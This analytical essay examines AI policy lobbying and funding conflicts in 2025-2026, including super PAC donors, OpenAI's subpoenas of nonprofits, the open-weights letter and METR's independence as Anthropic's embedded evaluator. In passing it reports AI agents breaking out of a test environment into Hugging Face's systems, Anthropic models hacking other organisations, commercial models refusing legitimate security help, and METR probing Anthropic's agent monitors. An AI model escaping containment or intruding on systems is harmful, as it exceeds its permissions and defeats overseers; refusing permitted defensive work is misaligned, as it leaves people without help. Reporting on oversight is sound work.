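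Public filings cannot resolve the contradiction. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. Legislators who believe this will give the super PAC's views as much weight as a large company's, even if OpenAI's lobbyists disagree with those views.

Only part of this money comes from backers with an interest in open models. In the first quarter of 2026, all $25 million of Leading the Future's income came from Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The firm has a clear interest in open models, but it has also invested in OpenAI. Brockman, another backer, helps run OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models. The other named backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; the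 investor Ron Conway; and the AI search company Perplexity. Meta and Nvidia, the large companies with the most to gain from open weights, are not among them.

The donors can agree on blocking state laws, which would cost both kinds of developer money. They have less reason to agree about open weights, which the influencer campaign did not mention. The campaign's message about China could even hurt the case for open weights, because several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A viewer frightened by the script might well conclude that the government should ban such models.

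Other undisclosed campaigns may have served chipmakers' interests. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similarity suggests coordination, but the influencers may have copied one another, and in the headline Johnston only asked whether someone had paid them.

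In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* counted more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" been paid. The articles they promoted ranged from defences of chip sales to China to attacks on "AI doomers". The campaigns apparently went through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, and most posts carried no sign of sponsorship. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Only that payment is documented, and the others are inferred. Nvidia benefits from open models, but these influencers were defending its exports.

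The American Edge Project is a better candidate for a front group with an interest in open weights. Facebook, now Meta, helped launch this advocacy nonprofit in 2020 and has been its best-known funder. The group has argued for American open-source AI as a way to compete with China, a position that suits Meta as the publisher of Llama. Journalists reported Facebook's role from the start, so anyone who looks up the group can find it, but someone who sees only its message could not guess the connection from its name. By the test applied to Strahle's post, that is partial disclosure. Meta's gifts do not show how much money went to open-source AI, because the project campaigns on technology policy more broadly.

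The clearest case of a hidden corporate sponsor in 2026 involved OpenAI, a closed lab acting on its own behalf. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, retold a San Francisco Standard report on the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The coalition had asked child safety organisations to endorse policy proposals without telling them that OpenAI had founded, funded and directed it. At least two organisations withdrew when they found out. The organisations' support gave the proposals credibility that OpenAI could not have gained by sponsoring them openly.

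### The same test for safety groups

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the opposite accusation in November 2025, blaming public hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). After leaving the post, he endorsed the Innovation Council, a group led by the former Trump aide Taylor Budowich that planned to spend $100 million on Republican candidates. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about the group's donors. It also found pages, since removed from the group's website, that called worries about job losses and AI safety "hoaxes". Sacks's endorsement makes him an inconsistent critic of hidden influence, but safety groups still have to account for their own donors.

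Public First Action, also a 501(c)(4), supports stricter AI rules and is the main opponent of Leading the Future in elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs: Public First (nonpartisan), Jobs and Democracy (supports Democrats) and Defending Our Values (supports Republicans). Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name.

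Anthropic's gift can make election spending easier even if none of its money reaches a candidate's race. If the gift covers the group's polling, events and salaries, the group can send other donors' money to the super PACs. Nothing suggests that the group broke the condition on the gift.

Six people gave to the super PACs directly, and the filings name them. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whose $500,000 was the largest disclosed individual gift. Cohen gave to counter the industry's political spending. He told Transformer that passing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard".

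Leading the Future was the more open of the two about its donors. It names all of them, including those behind the $13 million it passed to affiliated committees in the first quarter. Common Dreams accused the industry's super PACs of spending "dark money", which is wrong about Leading the Future itself but would fit Build American AI. At the time of Transformer's article, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit of its kind sending money to super PACs. A voter who saw one of the resulting advertisements could trace the money to the nonprofit but not to its donors.

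Disclosure on the industry side has gaps too. Perplexity cannot legally spend money on elections because it is a government contractor, so $100,000 reached Leading the Future through a technically separate company called Perplex AI. Public First Action has described its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech", although its one known donor was a technology company worth $380 billion at the time.

None of this makes Public First Action an astroturf group. It campaigns under its own name for what it says it wants, and its known donors evidently agree with it. It openly exists to influence elections and does not pose as a spontaneous movement. It does hide some of its donors, which is awkward because its top stated priority on AI is "Accountability and Transparency".

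Safety groups also pay video creators. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, funds creators to explain the risks of AI through its Digital Media Accelerator. ControlAI, a London campaign group, has sponsored YouTube videos on the subject. These payments are not secret, since the institute advertises its programme and ControlAI's sponsorships direct viewers to its own campaign. But even with a public programme, a creator who takes the institute's money and doesn't mention it in the video would leave viewers in the same position as Strahle's followers on 1 April, so the test has to be applied to each video.

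Some AI journalism is funded in a similar way. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from AI safety donors, pays for reporters' fellowships and publishes Transformer. The article in Transformer criticizing Public First Action is more credible because it ran against the sympathies of some of Transformer's funders.

Much of the evidence against the industry came from people who wanted to find it. The Midas Project, which uncovered Acutus, is itself an AI safety group. A reader who admired Johnston's article on Acutus commented underneath that the site should say where its own funding comes from. The code, the editing records and Leading the Future's reply are convincing regardless of who paid for the investigation. But nobody has searched safety campaigners' social media accounts as hard for unlabelled payments, so the fact that few have been found is only weak evidence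 that there are none.

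## The open-weights letter and the charge against closed laboratories, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, critics mostly accused donors and their grantees of distorting AI rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against a company, Anthropic. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture fits Anthropic better than it fits a foundation, because Anthropic could win customers if the law restricted open models. Moskovitz, one of the donors accused earlier, had also bought shares in Anthropic.

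### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had opposed licensing in 2023. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. The creatures stood for AI systems, which he called powerful and somewhat unpredictable. He wrote that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool.

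Clark's essay is meant to alarm, but it proposes no licences and does not mention open weights. He urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs and mental health and to publish details about models that misbehave. A suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He also made the reverse of Sacks's accusation, claiming that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

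Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) wrote that he had heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech and thought it sincere. He added that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. That is a reasonable point about Washington, but Sacks was complaining about state regulation, and Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to endorse SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

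A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) defended Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption but, with revenue running at $7 billion a year, did not qualify for it. The law is poor evidence of capture, because it spares startups and a duty to publish a protocol doesn't prevent anyone from releasing weights. Like SB 1047, it would have added little to Anthropic's costs.

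Anthropic had also opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, so Anthropic was hardly the main obstacle. Amodei also argued that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This holds for startups that buy from Anthropic, but those that build on open-weight models instead are customers it has lost.

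Sacks also took up the older complaint about staff, claiming that Anthropic kept Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), an article about the company's $20 million gift to Public First Action. Amodei had already answered that Anthropic hired from both parties and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term.

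### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that its critics were working for its competitors. Elon Musk had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company, and several nonprofits also opposed the change. Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI then used the lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

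OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", The Decoder reported. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and might be working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. It was fair to ask who funded Encode, since it had joined a lawsuit between competitors. Journalists later asked Build American AI much the same question.

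But the subpoenas went well beyond that question. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced the nine requests to Encode, which Kwon had posted himself. One asked for any contributions from Musk, another for every funder, with amounts and dates, and a third for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI. Kwon called this standard wording that lawyers negotiate down, and said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53. Zeff reported that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill. A list of donors could have shown whether Musk funded Encode, but Encode's correspondence about SB 53 would mainly have shown OpenAI how its opponents campaigned.

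The magistrate judge in the Musk case had similar doubts. In August 2025, after seeing how much material OpenAI was seeking, the judge reconsidered an earlier decision to let the company investigate Musk's attempt to buy it. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked further demands for evidence about the offer and any part Meta played in it.

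By Kwon's own account, the Encode subpoena produced almost nothing. Encode's lawyers denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests, and the period for gathering evidence then closed. Nathan Calvin said that Musk did not fund the group and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston said that the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so to fund it Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it" (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

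The groups withheld some documents, so the subpoenas could not prove that no rival was funding them. However, after a jury found against Musk, OpenAI published its own account of their dispute. OpenAI accused him of coordinating with Mark Zuckerberg to undermine the company, but named none of the seven nonprofits.

The subpoenas did hurt nonprofits. Johnston told Field that every insurer he approached had refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one because of the dispute. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

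### Warnings about Chinese models, July 2026

In July 2026 the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 made open weights a policy decision for the Trump administration, which reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that both laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Sacks objected that the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

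The article had firmer evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Amodei had argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe. OpenAI had warned about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A Chinese company can use it to build a strong model more cheaply after an American company has paid for much of the original work. OpenAI's spokesperson said that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, but did not explain how it would work.

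A crackdown on distillation could still hurt open models. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his office regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models feared that this view would lead to restrictions on independently built models. A closed laboratory would gain from such restrictions even if it had not asked for them.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who had advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can modify and study open-weight models much more freely than closed ones. He had no evident financial stake in the outcome, although as a user he had an interest in keeping the models. Sacks was attacking the Biden administration's AI agenda, so party loyalty can't explain Venkatasubramanian's argument for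 open weights.

### The letter and its signatories

On 24 July, four days after the reports of a possible ban, 25 companies and organisations published a letter to policymakers. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as leading the effort, and Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, attributed the main role to Microsoft.

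The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argued against prohibition because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and outsiders can't see how closed models fail. It asked for more computing power for startups and researchers and for no "premature restrictions". It defended distillation as a common technique but accepted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that the letter did not mention China.

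OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Anthropic had still not signed, but the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names. They included Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz's company Asana.

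Three policies were under discussion that summer, and the table shows how each would have affected the main companies' profits.

| Company | Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Mandatory testing of powerful models | Tighter limits on chip sales to China | What it argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gain | Mixed | Gain | Against the ban, for testing and chip limits |
| OpenAI | Gain | Mixed | Gain | Signed the letter, warned about distillation, wanted a national framework |
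| Google | Gain | Mixed | Gain | Signed the letter; Demis Hassabis proposed testing, voluntary at first |
| Meta | Mixed | Loss | Gain | Signed the letter; Zuckerberg wanted powerful AI spread widely |
| Nvidia | Loss | Loss | Loss | Helped lead the letter |

A ban would remove cheap competitors to closed models. It would also remove rivals to Meta's open-weight models, but it would set a precedent for restricting Meta's models too. Testing costs every developer money, and developers of open models would find the tests harder to pass. Limits on chip sales would weaken Chinese developers, and Nvidia would lose customers.

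Nvidia's argument was entirely in line with its interests. It supplies both camps, so it loses from any rule that reduces the number of models in use and has no reason to want closed laboratories to fail. When it launched an alliance for open and secure AI on 27 July, it wrote that "the world needs both closed and open models". Its interests don't make its security argument wrong. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in August. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. This is only one case, but it matches the situation the signatories had described.

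Although OpenAI sells mostly closed models, it gave up little by signing the letter. The letter committed its signatories to nothing, and its passage on unlawful copying left OpenAI free to keep complaining about distillation. OpenAI also publishes an open model. Signing may even have helped the company, since critics were accusing it of wanting to suppress its competitors.

### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

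In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that a ban on Chinese models would apply to American businesses but that terrorists and foreign armies would ignore it. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

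So Anthropic opposed the ban, the policy that would have protected it most directly. Amodei instead asked for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company gave up little by opposing the ban. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker could release a virus long before anyone could produce a vaccine.

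The effect of mandatory testing depends on what the testers examine. A closed laboratory can submit its model with safeguards such as filters, monitoring and the power to cut off users. Anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights, so a careful tester would have to judge an open model without them. A closed model might then pass while an equally capable open one fails. That could be the right result, but it would also give Anthropic an advantage over its open competitors. Anthropic's support for testing is weak evidence of its motives, because it would support the same rule whether it cared about safety, profit or both.

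Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. If those methods work, they will help Anthropic's competitors pass the tests.

The timing also counts somewhat in his favour. He had called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models in a June essay, before Kimi K3 made competition from open weights urgent. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* noted that the essay came out a day after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model. Later that month the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, yet Anthropic still asked for binding tests in July.

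The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but thought that limits on access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. It recommended regulating models according to their capability and risk, not their openness alone. Law firms also have an interest as users, because they handle confidential documents and have reason to want models they can run privately.

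### The dispute in August and the state of the rules

The charge returned in August, when the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Baker attributed the remark only to people he trusted. In the argument that followed, described by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks repeated the charge of capture and said that a testing agency would work like the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences. Models would wait in line for approval, he wrote, while China accepted no such limits.

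Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones, and that many of its proposals exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost. SB 53 supports his reply, which answers the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups. It does less for Anthropic's most direct competitors, which are large enough to be covered, or for startups that rely on those competitors' open models. Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is limited because a restaurant can fix problems after it opens, while a developer can't correct weights it has already published.

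The testing agency that Sacks attacked did not exist. According to Axios, the administration was close in early August to issuing a formal but voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones, but the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for either.

Some states had gone further, and the two closed laboratories disagreed there. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. If OpenAI had wanted rules that were costly for its competitors, the stricter bill would have served it better. Its choice fits the simpler motive of avoiding its own costs, which also explained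 its opposition to SB 1047.

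## Anthropic shares, Good Ventures and the evaluator METR, 2026

On 12 September 2026, weeks after Sacks attacked the idea of a testing agency, Amodei proposed a private alternative. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of such an evaluator and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026).

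Two days after the essay, Kevin Bass posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that METR could not judge Anthropic fairly because METR's funding depended on the value of Anthropic's shares. The post had nearly five million views by the time Protos published *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not vouch for the charge, but it looked up several of the records behind it.

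### The chain from Anthropic to METR

In Bass's account, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they grew to make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures funds nearly all of what Bass called the "Anthropic Network", including METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports articles on the dangers of AI in TIME, Science and other publications. Bass argued that when Anthropic's value rises, the network can afford more warnings and more evaluators. If Anthropic failed, the network would shrink or disappear, so by this argument METR could not risk a finding that hurt the company.

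The table marks each claim as documented, estimated (someone worked it out without a record that settles it) or false.

| Claim | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into a foundation | Documented | Forbes India's report of a move to a nonprofit, and his own statement |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Estimated | An upper limit from Forbes, multiplied by the company's value in May 2026 |
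| They are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Estimated, probably false in September | The foundation's filing does not list Anthropic by name |
| Good Ventures pays for METR | Estimated | METR's list of funders omits it but is incomplete |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | False | METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their free tokens |
| METR raises $142 million a year | False | Six months of commitments, doubled |
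| Coefficient Giving funds the Tarbell Center | Documented | Coefficient Giving's grant archive |
| Anthropic chose METR as an embedded evaluator | Documented | Amodei's essay and Anthropic's later announcement |

### What the shares are worth

The couple moved their stake in early 2025, and Forbes India estimated its value at $500 million in mid-November of that year. Bass gave that figure as the value in early 2025. According to Protos, Forbes later put the donated holding at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Bass wrote that the shares were worth "more than" $7.7 billion, but on these figures that is the most they could be worth.

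The two Forbes estimates, $500 million and 0.8 percent, are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic was worth only $62.5 billion in November 2025. A funding round three months later valued it at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Either the $500 million was far too low or the real stake is well below 0.8 percent. If the $500 million was right, and Anthropic was worth no more in November than in February, the couple owned at least about 0.13 percent.

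Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised both ends of the range. The company sold shares at $83 each, valuing it at around $1.5 trillion, and they closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put the closing value at $1.3 trillion for existing shares and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares the company has promised to employees and others.

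| Valuation of Anthropic | Stake at 0.13 percent | Stake at 0.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1.3 trillion (19 November, existing shares) | $1.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $2.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| $1.8 trillion (19 November, fully diluted) | $2.3 billion | $14.4 billion |

The November figures are slightly too high because Anthropic issued new shares in the listing, which reduced every earlier owner's percentage. They also don't account for any shares the foundation may have sold.

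Whether the shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio depends on the rest of its assets. Its latest available tax filing reported $10.1 billion in total. Dividing $7.7 billion by that total gives 76 percent, which is too high because the filing predates the May valuation and the total rises with the shares. If the filing included the shares at about $500 million, Good Ventures had $9.6 billion in other assets. Adding shares worth $7.7 billion brings the total to $17.3 billion, of which the shares are about 45 percent. At the low estimate of $1.3 billion, they are about 12 percent. At the highest figure in the table, they would have been 60 percent by the day of the listing. Bass's claim was therefore probably wrong when he made it, but it could have become true two months later.

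His prediction of collapse is wrong either way. The filing lists hundreds of public stocks, and Forbes India counted another $11 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune. The couple gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the foundation's $9.6 billion in other assets would last about 16 years if its Anthropic shares became worthless and those assets didn't grow.

Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought "no personal benefit". He disclosed more than his spokesman, who had declined to tell the Los Angeles Times which nonprofit held them. His reply answers a charge of personal greed, but Bass's charge was about institutions, and a foundation with Anthropic shares can make more grants when their price rises.

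Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. He is correct, because Good Ventures is a separate organisation, but Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants. One commenter objected that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. The commenter said it would be a conflict of interest if any of Coefficient Giving's board members were large donors to METR, but did not show that any were.

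### Who pays METR

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and METR's *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units by which AI companies meter the use of their models. The tokens have value, and without them METR would struggle to test a company's newest models, but they do not fund salaries.

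METR received its first large grant in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding group whose members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). On its website, METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several others. It does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving.

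That does not rule them out. METR thanks "many others" but names only four, and it receives money from pooled funds, which mix gifts from several donors. Its confidentiality policy also covers some funding information, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR could settle the question by publishing a full list of donors and amounts, if its donors agreed.

Bass's post does not mention a better documented tie between METR and an Anthropic shareholder. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, a rule it repeats in *Why donate?*, but the rule as worded does not cover a shareholder who works elsewhere. The amount METR received this way is not public, so the size of this conflict of interest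 is unknown.

The $142 million figure comes from a section heading in Protos's article. On 14 August METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, and Protos doubled that to get an annual rate. A donor's commitment may cover several years of spending, and nothing suggests that the next six months will bring as much. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. If METR is shorter of staff than of money, it has less reason to please a donor.

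Bass's theory fits two other evaluators better. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation on 1a3orn's list of Open Philanthropy's grantees, was reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report by October 2026. Redwood Research worked with METR on the investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and is funded by Coefficient Giving. Redwood was thus investigating OpenAI while funded on the advice of Coefficient Giving, whose main donors held shares in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Redwood's findings may still be right, but this is the conflict of interest Bass was looking for, and it is publicly documented.

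Stan also made a stronger version of the argument, about future money. The next wave of safety funding depends on two AI companies listing their shares, because their founders and staff plan to give away much of their wealth. Transformer reported that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of theirs. At the listing they held about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so the pledges came to about $120 billion. METR's rule should prevent it from taking gifts from people who still work at Anthropic. Most other safety nonprofits have announced no such rule, so Stan's charge will be stronger in 2027 than Bass's was in 2026.

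### The Tarbell Center

The money for journalism is easier to trace. Protos searched Coefficient Giving's archive and found two grants to the Tarbell Center totaling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledged that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors don't control its reporting.

Its publication Transformer takes the same position in *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025). Funders take no part in choosing stories and do not review them, reporters may not own shares in companies they cover, and articles about a funder disclose the relationship. Outsiders can't check whether Transformer follows most of these rules, but they can check the articles. Transformer has criticised Public First Action, and its article on Anthropic employees' giving traced the company's ties to effective altruism and included a note on Transformer's own funding. Critics of the "Anthropic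 Network" take some of their facts from Transformer, which is part of that network.

Bass's argument about the choice of subject is stronger. A donor that pays for reporters to cover AI's dangers will get more coverage of them, even if it never sees a draft. Whether that distorts the public's view depends on how much attention the subject would have received otherwise, and Bass doesn't make that comparison in his post.

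### SE Gyges on METR's independence

On 16 September the writer SE Gyges made a case against METR that does not depend on who owns shares. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic's staff and has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it gives METR.

METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared METR to an accounting firm, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books she was checking would generally have to step aside. Under such a rule, METR would probably have to decline work on Anthropic. Blaze Media, citing the New York Post, reported that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano,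 had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI.

METR's website lists 27 technical staff apart from its leaders, and they assess several companies. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic. If all six are technical staff, they are more than a fifth of the 27.

The most important argument is that METR's access can be revoked. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

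Anthropic has since met part of the objection. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms, which the company announced on 15 October. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators got less favorable terms; SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

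The parties bargained hard over those terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does, and no law requires Anthropic to keep them.

Gyges has the stronger criticism. Most of the facts behind it come from METR and Anthropic themselves, and it would stand even if Moskovitz had never bought a share. Bass's argument fails if any link in it is wrong, and there is no public record of the link to METR. But Gyges went too far when he wrote that embedding METR looked like an attempt to evade oversight, because a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have kept METR out. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that METR can find and publish problems at Anthropic but cannot make the company fix them.

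### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's published work gives some indication of how it treats Anthropic. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, its dated list of publications. On 8 May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automating AI research, which relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR judged that the survey gave little information about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and crude questions. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which METR called a significant issue.

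METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR no longer had any issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still wanted a bigger sample and better questions. It left the harsher review online and explained the differences in an appendix, so readers who suspect that Anthropic talked METR round can compare the two.

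All of this came before Bass's post. METR later published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report (20 October and 5 November). In late October Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discussed METR's work under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

That verdict can support either side. An honest evaluator that found weak methods and low risk would write this, but so might an evaluator that wanted to look tough without harming the company. The verdict is more sensitive because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and a judgement of low risk was good for the sale. A finding that delayed a release or embarrassed the company before its listing would have been stronger evidence of METR's independence. METR's report on the four hacking incidents might contain such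 a finding, but the report isn't in the list of publications, which runs to 5 November.

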